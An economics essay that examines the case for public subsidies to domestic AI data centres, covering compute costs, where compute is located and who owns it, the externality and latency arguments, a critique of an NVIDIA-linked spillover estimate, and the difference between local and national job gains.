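# The economic case for subsidising domestic AI computing: externalities, coordination failures and public goods

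## Data centres as an industry, and when economists favour intervention

Compute is the processing power of computer chips. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the word refers mainly to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. These chips are housed in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling systems. Many governments offer developers tax exemptions, grants, public land or quicker permits to build data centres domestically. Economists call this industrial policy, and they recognise a few reasons why it may work better than leaving investors alone. Judging whether those reasons apply to data centres requires knowing what the facilities do, what they cost and who pays for them now.

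### What a data centre does and what it costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run specialised AI chips. As a rule of thumb, "neighbouring" means less than 10 km apart. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs.

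The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together, often for weeks or months, to produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits a very large body of data. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question or screen a bank payment for fraud. Deloitte estimates that inference accounts for about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023 (cited in Collyns, *Data Centers*, 2026).

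Data centres also differ in who uses them. A hyperscale operator, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta, builds very large facilities for its own cloud and AI services. A colocation company, such as Equinix or Digital Realty, rents space and power to firms that bring their own machines. The distinction has become less clear. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, describes hyperscale operators that now lease buildings or enter joint ventures because their own cash no longer covers their plans. As a result, the company that uses the chips often doesn't own the site.

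Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that a campus with one gigawatt (GW) of capacity costs about $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Bank of America puts the hardware share at about 80%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). They note that this equipment sells for similar prices around the world. Land, labour and construction costs, which do vary between countries, therefore make up a small part of the total cost.

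Electricity is a small part of the annual cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW American facility costs $8.5 billion a year, with the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. The model assumes power at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that run at 71% of capacity and a 14% overhead for cooling and other supporting systems. That works out at roughly $590 million a year for electricity, or 7% of the total. The lifetime of the IT equipment has a much larger effect, with the annual cost at about $13 billion if it lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

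This cost structure limits what a host country gets from the investment itself. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. When a government attracts a $41 billion campus, some $27 billion of that is spent on machines, and nearly all of the $27 billion leaves the country unless the host is Taiwan or the United States, where the main chip designers are. Few people work on the site once it is built. CSIS's *Powering Innovation*, a paper from a Washington think tank that favours expansion, gives up to 1,500 workers during construction of a typical large data centre and a little over 50 permanent posts. CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, reckons that a billion-euro facility may employ only a few dozen technicians.

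Data centres need a lot of power. One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW of AI demand at around 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American facility worth about $10 billion over its life. They found that a one-year delay in getting the chips running would reduce that value by $543 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax incentives. The model rests mostly on public data and they call its conclusions tentative, but the larger loss from delay helps to explain why developers accept expensive power and avoid slow grids. They estimate that a project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States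 and 42 in Germany.

### Where the compute is and who pays for it

AI compute is much more concentrated than the world economy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. A Taiwanese news report on the same release, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of them are weaker models.

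Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025. They add that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana. *Compute Forecast*, by the scenario project Europe 2031, estimates that known European sites will total about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and nearly 21 GW by 2031, generously assuming that developers complete most of what they have announced. Ordinary data centres are more evenly spread across countries. According to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, the United States has nearly 40% of the world's colocation capacity, about half its share of new AI compute.

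Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so compute can be located in one country and owned by a company from another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show how far location and ownership can differ across the whole AI supply chain. Swiss companies are linked to nine recorded positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither ownership nor location by itself gives a government control. "Domestic compute" means compute physically located in the country, whoever owns it, so a subsidy for it may go entirely to foreign shareholders.

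The same five companies invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026. Collyns puts that at about 9% of all capital expenditure in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with the 2.2% Collyns gives for nineteenth-century railways. Forecasts this far out deserve caution, since the International Energy Agency's scenarios for world data centre capacity in 2030, as Collyns reports them, range from 158 to 305 GW.

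Sums of this size make it hard to argue that data centres in general lack investors. A country may still fail to attract that investment, and a particular kind of compute may still go unbuilt, but anyone arguing for public money has to identify what private investors are failing to fund.

### Why importance is not enough

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define industrial policies as those that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" in pursuit of a public goal, such as growth, good jobs, a greener economy or the revival of a poor region. The definition centres on the government's choice to promote one activity and, usually without announcing it, not another. It covers services as well as manufacturing, and instruments other than subsidies, such as exemptions from regulation or the provision of land and training.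 It therefore includes the sales tax exemptions that most American states give to data centre equipment and the French government's list of ready sites for large AI facilities.

The economy's reliance on computing does not by itself give a government reason to subsidise it, though supporters of subsidies often begin there. A commentary from the University of Queensland (2026) likens computing power to steel, an input to almost everything else, and lists the manufacturers, hospitals, banks and farmers who become more productive by using it. But a manufacturer who gains from computing will pay for it, as buyers mostly do for other important goods such as bread and electricity, and that payment gives the data centre's owner a reason to build.

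Jobs and investment do not settle whether intervention is justified either. *Data centres*, a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics, argues that the people and capital a data centre uses in Britain are, if anything, a cost at the national level, because they could be used for something else.

Economists first look for a market failure, where private decisions miss a possible gain to society. Suppose a data centre would cost its investor 100 over its lifetime. If the investor expects revenue of 110, they will build it without help, and a subsidy would only transfer public money to them. If they expect 90 and nobody else would benefit, they won't build it, and shouldn't, because its inputs are worth more elsewhere. Support is worthwhile if the investor expects 90 but other people would gain 20 for which they would never pay. A subsidy of 10 then covers the investor's expected loss and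 secures the benefit of 20. If R is revenue, C is cost and E is the benefit to others, the condition for worthwhile support is R < C < R + E.

The three rationales that Juhász and colleagues set out correspond to different reasons why a worthwhile project might not pay:

- **Externalities** are benefits or costs that fall on people outside a transaction, so that E is not zero. For a benefit, the authors' remedy is a Pigouvian subsidy, a payment equal to the external benefit and aimed at the activity that produces it.
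- **Coordination failures** arise when R is too low only because other investors, whose projects would make this one profitable, are waiting as well. Governments can bring the parties together to commit at the same time, or offer guarantees that cost nothing if the investments succeed as expected.
- **Activity-specific public inputs** are things such as a port, a power line or a training course, which serve particular industries or places. Without them C may be prohibitive, and the remedy is for the government to provide them itself.

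A policy should address the problem that is holding back investment. A tax credit is of little use to a developer who is waiting for a grid connection, and a government that pays one has spent money without solving the problem. Juhász and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that a policy that raises investment in steel when the market failures are in pharmaceuticals is effective but inefficient. They consider the theoretical case for industrial policy strong, and say the controversy is over whether governments know enough, and are independent enough of lobbies, to act on it.

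### Whether the machines have to be at home

Data centres can serve users abroad over a network, which complicates the case for subsidising them in a way that does not arise for a port or a steelworks. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and treats foreign cloud services as a partial substitute for domestic data centres. If a hospital in Lisbon reads scans with a model running in Virginia, the faster diagnosis still happens in Lisbon. Some of that gain may be external, but Portugal does not need a data centre of its own to get it.

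A location-dependent benefit is one that a country gets only if the data centre is within its borders. In the numerical example, suppose that 15 of the 20 in outside benefits comes from compute that local firms could rent just as well from abroad. Hosting the data centre then brings the country only 5, while the subsidy costs it 10. A project can therefore be worthwhile for the world as a whole without being worth the subsidy to the country that pays for it.

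Distance, data transmission costs and the law make the substitution only partial. Collyns holds that training could take place offshore, wherever energy is cheap and abundant, while inference needs to be near centres of population so that fraud checks, AI agents and self-driving cars can respond without delay. The need for quick responses is a good reason not to serve Europe from a distant desert, but a weaker reason to serve each European country from within its own borders, since a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 km and back in about ten milliseconds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention that some developers are reportedly already turning to Belgium because of the backlog on the German grid. Legal jurisdiction and most taxes, however, do follow national borders.

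Any argument for subsidising domestic compute therefore has to answer four questions.

1. Is there a benefit that the investor cannot collect? If customers already pay for it, the investor has already counted it.
2. Does the benefit stay in the country that pays? Knowledge that engineers publish openly helps foreign rivals as much as local firms.
3. Does it depend on where the machines stand? The Lisbon hospital's gain stays in Portugal, yet it does not depend on a Portuguese data centre.
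4. Would the policy change what gets built, at a cost below the gain? The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to build more, warns against using the government's AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning and power, as a label for projects that would happen anyway.

Externalities are often considered the most relevant of the three rationales for compute, though explicit published rankings are hard to find. CSIS comes closest, arguing that private developers do not capture many of the broader economic and strategic benefits of data centres and that this gives "a strong rationale for policy intervention", but it does not compare that rationale with the other two. The World Bank lists externalities and coordination failures together, and the "public goods characteristics" it describes are really spillovers in research and productivity.

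Externalities are plausibly the first reason to consider for a subsidy. Investors have plenty of money and the owners of compute can charge for its use, so any underinvestment seems most likely to come from benefits they cannot charge for. But externalities can also be costs. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a study of the American buildout, uses the term for environmental damage, for which the standard remedy is a tax.

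## Benefits that data centre owners cannot charge for

Juhász and colleagues give several examples of positive externalities, which are benefits to others that a firm isn't paid for. Firms learn from one another's research and production experience. The first firm to make a product in a country finds out what it costs to make there, and later entrants get that information free. Buying from a domestic supplier can make a country more secure, and creating good jobs can reduce crime and drug addiction in a town. Besides security and jobs, the benefits usually claimed for data centres are knowledge, productivity and faster AI services.

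### How large a subsidy an external benefit justifies

Suppose a data centre would cost 100 over its lifetime and its investor expects revenue of 95. Other people would gain 10 without paying for it. The project meets the condition for worthwhile support, R < C < R + E, because the cost of 100 lies between the revenue of 95 and the total benefit of 105.

A subsidy of 5 or more will persuade the investor to build. The public gets back at least what it pays in tax as long as the subsidy is no more than 10, and anything above that is a gift to the investor. A standing offer above 10 also attracts projects that cost more than their total benefit. If the offer is 15, an investor who expects revenue of only 86 will build, although the project costs 100 and its total benefit is 96.

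An investor who expects revenue of 120 builds without help, so a subsidy produces no extra benefit, whether the external benefit is 10 or 50. Evidence that data centres have large spillovers is therefore not enough to justify paying for them, because a subsidy should be judged only by the spillovers from projects that would not be built without it. Private companies already invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centres, so many projects must be ones that would go ahead without a subsidy.

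Officials can't easily tell which projects need a subsidy, because developers who expect to profit without one have an incentive to understate their expected returns. A government could pay every project the same subsidy without knowing what each investor expects, but it would then also pay for projects that didn't need support.

If a country would get most of the external benefit from a data centre even when it is built abroad, its government may leave another government to pay for hosting it. If every government does this, the data centre may never be built. The natural remedy is for the countries that benefit to share the cost, which in Europe would mean common funding rather than rival national subsidies.

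### Gains that are not externalities

Much of what supporters count as wider benefit goes to paying customers. Frontier Economics describes the main benefit as infrastructure that lets other organisations work more efficiently, innovate faster and withstand disruption, but most of those organisations buy the service. techUK, the British technology trade association, points out that almost every job in the country relies on a data centre. This shows how useful data centres are, but it does not measure how much of their value owners are not paid for.

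Customers often value a service at more than its price, and they keep the difference, so that gain stays within the transaction. It can discourage investment only when a new facility is so large relative to its market that it pushes the price down and its owner collects only part of the value it creates. This is rare in a country that can buy compute from abroad, but it might happen where laws keep certain data in the country, at least for that data.

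Pecuniary effects are gains and losses that reach people only through changed prices. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres raise local employment and are followed by lasting increases in house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. A homeowner who sells at the higher price gains what the buyer loses. Likewise, households pay more for power and electricity producers receive more. These transfers can be unfair, and a government may want to compensate the losers, but they don't show that the market has built too few or too many data centres. Exhaust from a data centre's diesel generators is different, because it harms the neighbours who breathe it and nobody receives a matching gain.

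Totals for jobs and output are a third source of confusion. techUK credits data centres with £4.7 billion a year in gross value added (GVA, a measure of output close to GDP), 43,500 jobs and £640 million in tax. Michael Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* explains that the input-output models typically used to estimate job creation measure gross effects, which amounts to assuming that employers can always find more workers without taking them from anyone else. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to wire a server hall, the total rises by one job even though the hospital project has lost one.

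The tax a foreign owner pays is a gain to the host country but a cost to the owner, and it depends on where the data centre is built. The amounts are modest. Alderson estimates in *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?*, a post on his technology blog, that a 100 MW campus in west London pays about £6 million a year in business rates, the British tax on commercial property. He also estimates that moving all 30 GW of data centres under construction worldwide to Britain would raise about £3 billion a year, or 0.2% of public spending. Corporate income tax would add to this. A government that uses a tax exemption to attract a data centre gives up part of the benefit that it could most easily have kept.

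#### Winning profits from foreign rivals

Some governments hope that subsidies will help their own companies take business from foreign ones. In an industry with only a few large firms, prices stay above cost, so a subsidy can help the home firm win sales and profits. James Brander and Barbara Spencer set out this theory of strategic trade policy in the early 1980s. The argument does not depend on an externality, because the home country gains profits that another country would otherwise have had. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that the best policy depends on how the firms compete, and can be an export tax if they compete on price.

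Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, add an externality to the theory. In their model there are two firms, one in each country, and each firm's product is worth more to a buyer when more of it is in use, as with equipment that shares a technical standard. Buyers ignore the value that their own purchase has for others, so they buy too little. The price they will pay for product *i* is

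p<sub>i</sub> = a + r<sub>i</sub> − (1 − b<sub>i</sub>)q<sub>i</sub> − m q<sub>j</sub>

where q<sub>i</sub> is the quantity of that product, q<sub>j</sub> the quantity of its rival and a the basic level of demand. Research that improves the product adds r<sub>i</sub>. The strength of the network externality is b<sub>i</sub>, and m measures how closely the products substitute for each other, from 1 for identical products through 0 for unrelated ones to negative values for products that people use together. Each government subsidises its own firm's research. The home government, where all the buyers live, can also tax the foreign firm's sales or subsidise them.

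For unrelated products, the best home subsidy is a share 1/(1 + 2(1 − b)) of the research cost, where b is the strength of the network externality. The share is a third when b is zero and a half when b is 0.5. It is positive even without a network externality because a firm with market power produces too little. For related products, Hashimzade and Sun use numerical examples, which they offer as illustrations rather than forecasts. When the externality is weak and the products are fairly close substitutes, the foreign country loses more than the home country gains. As the externality gets stronger, the home gain eventually exceeds the foreign loss. Both countries gain only if the externality is strong and the products are weak substitutes or complements. If the products are substitutes, a gain for both also requires the home country to subsidise imports instead of taxing them.

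These results offer little support for subsidising data centres. An hour on a given chip is much the same product in Dublin as in Ohio, so compute from different countries is a close substitute. The externality comes from how many people use a product, wherever the servers are, and the subsidies in the model pay for research rather than buildings. The model also assumes that home residents own the home firm. When a European government subsidises an American company's data centre, any profit won from rivals goes to that company's shareholders.

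### What might spill over from a data centre

#### Know-how from building and running clusters

*What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), by the policy non-profit The Future Society, surveys the benefits that supporters claim for hosting data centres in Europe. It gives expertise in building and operating data centres as an example of a benefit that follows directly from hosting them, without any bargaining over access. People who have built one large cluster could help universities, governments and other firms build the next.

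The skills engineers gain at a data centre are an externality to the extent that the engineers change jobs and their first employer cannot charge for what they learned. The benefit is also partly local, since an engineer who has worked on a cluster in Spain is more likely than one in Texas to work on the next Spanish one. However, few people gain these skills, because a large data centre has only about fifty permanent posts. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) also warns in the evidence annex to its Compute Roadmap that global hyperscale operators often rely on imported equipment and talent.

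What later developers learn from a country's first project may matter more. The first developer to build a gigawatt campus finds out how long the grid connection takes, which local contractors can install liquid cooling and how planners react, and later developers can use that information. It is useful mainly in that country, but it soon loses its value. Britain already has around 330 data centres, by DSIT's count, and developers would learn very little from another ordinary one. This externality could justify help for the first project of a new type, but it is a weak reason to help the tenth.

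There is strong evidence that some facilities spread knowledge to the area around them, though it comes from research sites. *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Outcomes* (Helper, Makan and Shoag, 2026) studies the National Laboratories that the United States set up in the 1940s and 1950s. Officials chose the sites largely for security and political reasons, and archives show the runners-up, so the comparison between places is unusually fair. In the counties that got a laboratory, inventors who did not work there began to patent more. Their patents moved towards the laboratory's fields and cited its patents more often. Retail sales and household incomes rose for decades, and wages rose for existing residents who stayed, especially graduates. This happened even though much of the early nuclear work was secret.

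Companies' research sites seem to have similar effects. NBER's *The Geographic Expansion of Innovative Firms*, a summary of work by Craig Chikis, Benny Kleinman and Marta Prato, reports that local inventors benefit when large firms do research nearby. But unlike a laboratory full of scientists who live in the area, a server hall has a few dozen technicians, and the researchers who use its chips may be on another continent.

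Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long term local prosperity* (2026) concludes that the usual American data centre deal brings construction jobs and revenue but little lasting local benefit. It advises regions to trade access to sites and power for investment in local innovation and talent. If the spillover comes from researchers and training, however, a government can also pay for those directly. Juhász and colleagues recommend aiming a subsidy at the source of the externality, which in that case is the researchers and training rather than the building.

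#### Cheaper AI for local firms

A firm that pays less for AI because of a nearby data centre is a customer, so its saving is not an externality. The data centre may not lower the firm's costs anyway. Operators sell much of their compute to users elsewhere, and Alderson argues that racks in Slough owned by a global company will serve global demand. In *Datacenter Delusions*, an essay on the compute strategies of countries other than the United States and China, Leicht expects that running all of a country's AI at home would almost always cost much more than importing the service. The government would then have to subsidise the price or require domestic customers to buy the domestic service.

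British costs support this. DSIT gives annual operating costs of £9.5 per watt in London, £8.4 in northern Virginia and £8.5 in Spain and Norway, which makes London about 13% more expensive than Virginia. The annex also puts the cost of training GPT-4 in Britain at about £9.5 billion, about £1 billion more than in the United States. That figure is unrealistic because it adds the cost of running a 1 GW data centre for a year to an assumed £32 million for the training, while elsewhere in the annex DSIT puts GPT-4's power needs at 10 to 100 MW.

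Firms learn from one another how to use AI. If a logistics company finds a good way to plan its routes with a model, others will soon copy it without paying. Their benefit is an externality, and much of it stays in the country where the company works. But the company could rent the chips from anywhere, so this is a reason to encourage firms to adopt AI rather than to subsidise domestic computing.

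#### Research and start-ups

Research has external benefits by almost any account, because other people can use published results for free. One of DSIT's examples is RETFound, a model for diagnosing eye disease that researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained on 1.6 million retinal images. They used 8 to 16 chips for a month. They reduced the images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128 because computing resources were limited and they had to store the data securely.

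More compute would have helped RETFound's researchers, and patients elsewhere would have shared the benefit without paying. But the researchers needed only a budget for perhaps a few dozen chips and somewhere they could lawfully keep medical scans. A gigawatt campus, which DSIT estimates can run about a million high-end chips, would not have given them the budget or the lawful storage just by being in Britain. A grant that they could spend with any suitable provider would address the externality more directly. The legal requirement would then be the only reason for the machines to be in Britain.

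Supporters also expect compute to attract start-ups and skilled workers. The Future Society reports this claim with the condition that the compute comes with agreements guaranteeing access to the most advanced models. Britain's experience suggests that start-ups don't need large data centres nearby. It led Europe in newly funded AI start-ups and private AI investment through 2024, according to Hills's post *‘AI Maker, Not an AI Taker’* on the blog of the chip company NVIDIA. At the time it had about 3% of the world's data centre capacity. Start-ups might still benefit from more compute at home, but talent, finance and customers have evidently gathered without it.

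### Which uses need the machines nearby

Latency is the delay between sending a request and getting a response. Of the benefits that supporters claim, lower latency is the one most obviously tied to location, because part of the delay comes from distance. How much this matters depends on what the chips are used for.

Developers can train models on compute overseas because, according to DSIT, a round trip of more than 100 milliseconds is generally acceptable for training. For uses of finished models that need a quick response, DSIT gives a typical requirement of 15 to 200 milliseconds. Alderson estimates the round trip from Britain at 10 to 20 milliseconds to continental Europe, 80 to the American east coast and 200 to Asia. A service that must respond within 200 milliseconds could therefore run in Virginia if the model itself took less than 120. A 15-millisecond limit would require an extremely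 fast model running in Britain or just across the Channel.

DSIT's figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. The training threshold comes from models and interviews by the consultancy McKinsey. The range for finished models comes from a hardware maker's product paper and a benchmark's documentation. DSIT also used four AI research tools to help with the evidence review.

Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, break the delay into its parts. In slightly simplified notation, a task can run at a distant site only if

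L<sub>user</sub> + n × L<sub>site</sub> + L<sub>queue</sub> + L<sub>model</sub> ≤ τ

The first term is the delay between the user and the service's local entry point. L<sub>site</sub> is the round-trip time from there to the chips, and n is the number of round trips the task needs. The remaining terms are the wait for a free chip and the time the model takes, and τ is the longest delay the user will accept.

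Distance hardly matters for an ordinary chatbot. Alderson puts the wait for the first word from Anthropic's Opus models at 1.6 to 3.6 seconds, so the 80-millisecond delay to America is at most 5% of that. Distance matters more when a task needs many exchanges in sequence. For example, an AI agent in Virginia that has to consult a database in London ten times, one after another, spends 0.8 seconds on travel alone. Moving a task can also mean copying its data or repeating work that the first site had stored, and the law may forbid the move. Luo and Yang use a stylised simulation to sort tasks into local, regional and distant ones on this basis, but they do not estimate how much of the world's AI use falls into each group.

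Measurements from real services suggest that queues can matter more than distance. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) took more than 900,000 measurements in August 2025 and January 2026, sending short requests from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to a small AI model running in six. The typical response was fastest from the nearest region. But for requests from London, northern Virginia and Oregon, the time within which 95% of responses arrived was shortest when the request went to another continent. Network delays were stable, so Martin and Dogar think waiting for busy chips is the likely cause, though they could not see inside Amazon's system. Adding chips in London or sending some of its work to places with spare chips would shorten the queue there.

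*HACO* (2026) documents that Amazon's Bedrock service can already route a customer's requests across several regions, or across the world, and that the network company Cloudflare doesn't tell developers where their requests will run. A nearby data centre also may not offer a good model. When Martin and Dogar wrote, Bedrock operated in 30 regions, but only three of them offered Claude Opus 4.1, one of the more capable models.

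Self-driving cars are a popular example of a use of AI that needs an immediate response, and DSIT lists them among the technologies that need compute in Britain. A car has milliseconds to avoid an obstacle and may lose its connection, so *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns driving to computers at or near where the data arises, such as in the car itself. DSIT makes a similar point about such computers elsewhere in its annex. The example therefore supports putting good chips in cars rather than building data centres in Britain.

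The better argument for location is that other machines may need data centres nearby. *InFactPlanner* (2026) expects AI agents in robotics and manufacturing to need fast responses and constant contact with sensors, and therefore a dense network of small and medium-sized data centres alongside the giant ones. If that is right, a country with many factories will need small AI computing sites close to them, and the gigawatt campuses that governments compete for are a poor substitute.

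Even where distance matters, the benefit of speed usually goes to someone who can pay for it. A trading firm will pay high rent to be near an exchange, and a manufacturer will pay for a robot that responds without delay. In such cases the benefit of low latency depends on location but is not external, so private investors have a reason to supply it.

### The Public First estimate

The largest published estimate of local spillovers in Britain comes from Public First, a policy consultancy. Its report *Data centre access and local economic growth* (Bater, 2025) estimates that doubling an area's access to data centres could raise its output by up to 2.07%. Across the country, this could add about £36.5 billion, or roughly 1.3% of the British economy. A "modest" increase in access could add £5 billion.

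Public First measured very small statistical areas' access to data centres with a gravity model, which gives more weight to larger and nearer sites. The weight falls with the square of the distance, so a 100 MW site 10 km away counts as much as a 400 MW site 20 km away. Public First then used a regression to test whether areas with better access had higher output, controlling for population, employment density, electricity infrastructure and the local mix of industries, among other factors. It also ran an event study, which tracked areas before and after their access passed a threshold of 15 to 20 MW. The effect peaked about five years after construction.

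The design can show that output and access go together after allowing for the listed differences, and that output tends to rise after access improves. It is weaker evidence that the data centres cause the rise, because developers choose places with good connections and growing demand, which would probably have grown anyway. Frontier Economics likewise notes that data centre clusters in general may simply form where conditions are already favourable. The laboratory study could use runner-up sites for comparison, but Public First relied on control variables, which cannot capture everything a developer knows about a site.

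The distance weighting raises another doubt. In the measure of access, a data centre 20 km away counts for a quarter as much as one 10 km away, but a signal's round trip to it takes only about a tenth of a millisecond longer, which no user would notice. Any association the regression finds over such short distances is therefore unlikely to come from faster computing. It could come from visits by technicians, shared fibre or simply the tendency of prosperous business districts and data centres to be near each other.

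Turning the local result into a national total requires the further assumption that growth near data centres does not come at the expense of other places. A software firm that moves from Leeds to Slough, for example, raises output in Slough by lowering it in Leeds. Local output also includes the data centre's own output and its customers' gains, neither of which is an externality.

The total also looks suspiciously large. Doubling access everywhere would take roughly another 1.8 GW, the capacity that DSIT says Britain already has. At the $41 billion per gigawatt that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for an AI campus, this would cost about $74 billion. An extra £36.5 billion a year (nearly $50 billion) would match that cost in about eighteen months. A return that large suggests that the regression estimate includes the effects of other advantages of the places where data centres are located.

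The evidence also comes from data centres that predate the chatbot boom. A data centre with a five-year record in June 2025 dates from 2020 or earlier, and would mostly have housed ordinary computing for business customers rather than AI. A training campus that serves users all over the world may affect the surrounding district quite differently.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, was closely involved in the research. Public First describes the work as "shared with NVIDIA" for London Tech Week and as "our research with NVIDIA". Hills cited it on NVIDIA's blog the same day and presented new British orders for NVIDIA chips as a response to the opportunity, including 10,000 for the cloud company Nscale and 4,000 for its competitor Nebius. Three months later, NVIDIA announced plans for up to 120,000 of its chips in British data centres, with investment of up to £11 billion. NVIDIA's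 commercial interest is a reason to want the full model and data published before a government relies on the estimate, though it does not make the estimate wrong.

### Whether location matters enough

Frontier Economics makes a more careful productivity argument. It compares a data centre to Heathrow, whose main value is the connections it gives the rest of the economy rather than its payroll. Besides latency, it gives three reasons why a data centre's connections may depend on location. Firms that keep their own machines in a colocation site need to visit them. Cloud companies constantly copy data between neighbouring data centres so that one can take over if another fails, and this works only over short distances. Internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another, become more useful as more networks join.

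The last of these is the best candidate for a true externality. When a network joins an exchange in London, every existing member can reach it more cheaply, and the newcomer is not paid for this benefit. The benefit also depends on being physically present at the exchange. But the owner of a well-connected building can collect part of the value by charging higher rents. A remote training campus also adds little to an exchange. The other two involve services to customers, who can pay for them. Frontier Economics adds that a data centre may prompt investment in fibre, heating networks or the grid that others can share, though this depends on what those others build.

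Alderson and Leicht doubt that a country gains much just from hosting compute. Alderson mainly argues that most uses of AI work well on machines abroad, and that a data centre's location gives domestic users no right to use it. A government worried about access can buy capacity by contract, wherever the data centre is. Leicht objects that governments build first and look for a purpose afterwards. He distinguishes compute for a few specialised uses, for all domestic use, for training specialised models and for training the most advanced ones. Each needs different chips and security, and he thinks many national plans fit none of them.

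Both accept exceptions. Alderson grants that live voice and video benefit from short distances, though he thinks sites elsewhere in Europe are close enough. He also grants that it may be right to keep sensitive health data in the country. Leicht accepts that some uses are too sensitive, important or urgent to run abroad.

Services that need very low network delay are exceptions now, but technical change could make them more important. Frontier Economics includes emerging real-time applications among the services for which milliseconds can matter, whereas Alderson compares network delay with the response time of a slow text model. If models get faster and agents make more round trips, distance will account for a larger share of the wait, and these services may become a substantial part of the market. A country that delays building data centres until then could wait years for planning approval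 and grid connections.

Customers who need speed will be willing to pay for it, so private developers have reason to build for them. If planning and the grid hold those developers up, a government should fix planning and the grid. The evidence so far favours those who are sceptical of subsidies. Frontier Economics shows that location matters to some users, but the case for a subsidy also requires that the data centre's owner cannot charge for the benefit, and in most of its examples the owner can.

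Frontier Economics concedes that supporters rarely measure the effects they describe. It proposes valuing benefits one at a time, such as the outages that a nearby backup site prevents, and testing whether firms become more productive after data centre capacity arrives, while accounting for why developers chose the location. Because developers usually consider several sites, researchers could compare the chosen places with those that narrowly missed out, as Helper and colleagues did for the laboratories. This would be a much better test than any that supporters of British data centres have yet offered.

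## Jobs, suppliers and prices around data centres

Economists have begun to make such comparisons for American counties, but so far they have studied jobs, wages and house prices rather than firms' productivity. Their estimates range from no measurable effect on employment to a gain of several per cent. Even a large local gain would not justify a national subsidy if it came only from moving work from one place to another.

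### When a local gain is a national one

Agglomeration is the gain that firms get from being near one another. A cluster of firms can support specialist suppliers that no single firm could keep busy. Workers can change employers without moving house, and they take ideas with them. The gain is external because a firm that joins a cluster improves conditions for the firms already there and isn't paid for it.

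Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, grew this way. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, an early internet exchange point opened in Washington in the early 1990s and soon extended into Virginia. Start-ups and telecommunications companies moved close to it, Equinix built its first large data centre there in 1998, and the fibre network grew rapidly as a result. Data centres clearly benefited from being near other networks and one another. It is less clear how much they benefit firms in other industries, or a county without an existing cluster.

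A related idea is the local multiplier, the number of further jobs that appear in an area for each new job in an industry that sells outside it. Technicians at a data centre eat in local restaurants, and the building needs electricians. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated in 2010 that each new job in such an industry in an American city brings about 1.6 more in local services. A later estimate for high-tech jobs is 2.5. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) uses both estimates as benchmarks. Developers usually base their forecasts on input-output models instead, which give only gross counts. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* explains that these models add together the jobs at the site, at its suppliers and from all these workers' household spending.

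For the country, the value of a new job is what the worker produces in it minus what they would have produced elsewhere. Suppose a data centre brings 1,000 jobs to a county, each producing $80,000 a year. If 700 of the workers leave equally productive jobs in other counties, their moves add nothing to national output. Another 200 leave jobs in which they each produced $60,000 a year, a gain of $4 million. The last 100 were unemployed and valued their free time at $30,000 a year each, a gain of $5 million. The county's output rises by $80 million a year, but the country gains only $9 million. Much of that gain goes to the workers as higher pay, which is not an externality except for the extra tax they pay and the unemployment benefit they no longer draw.

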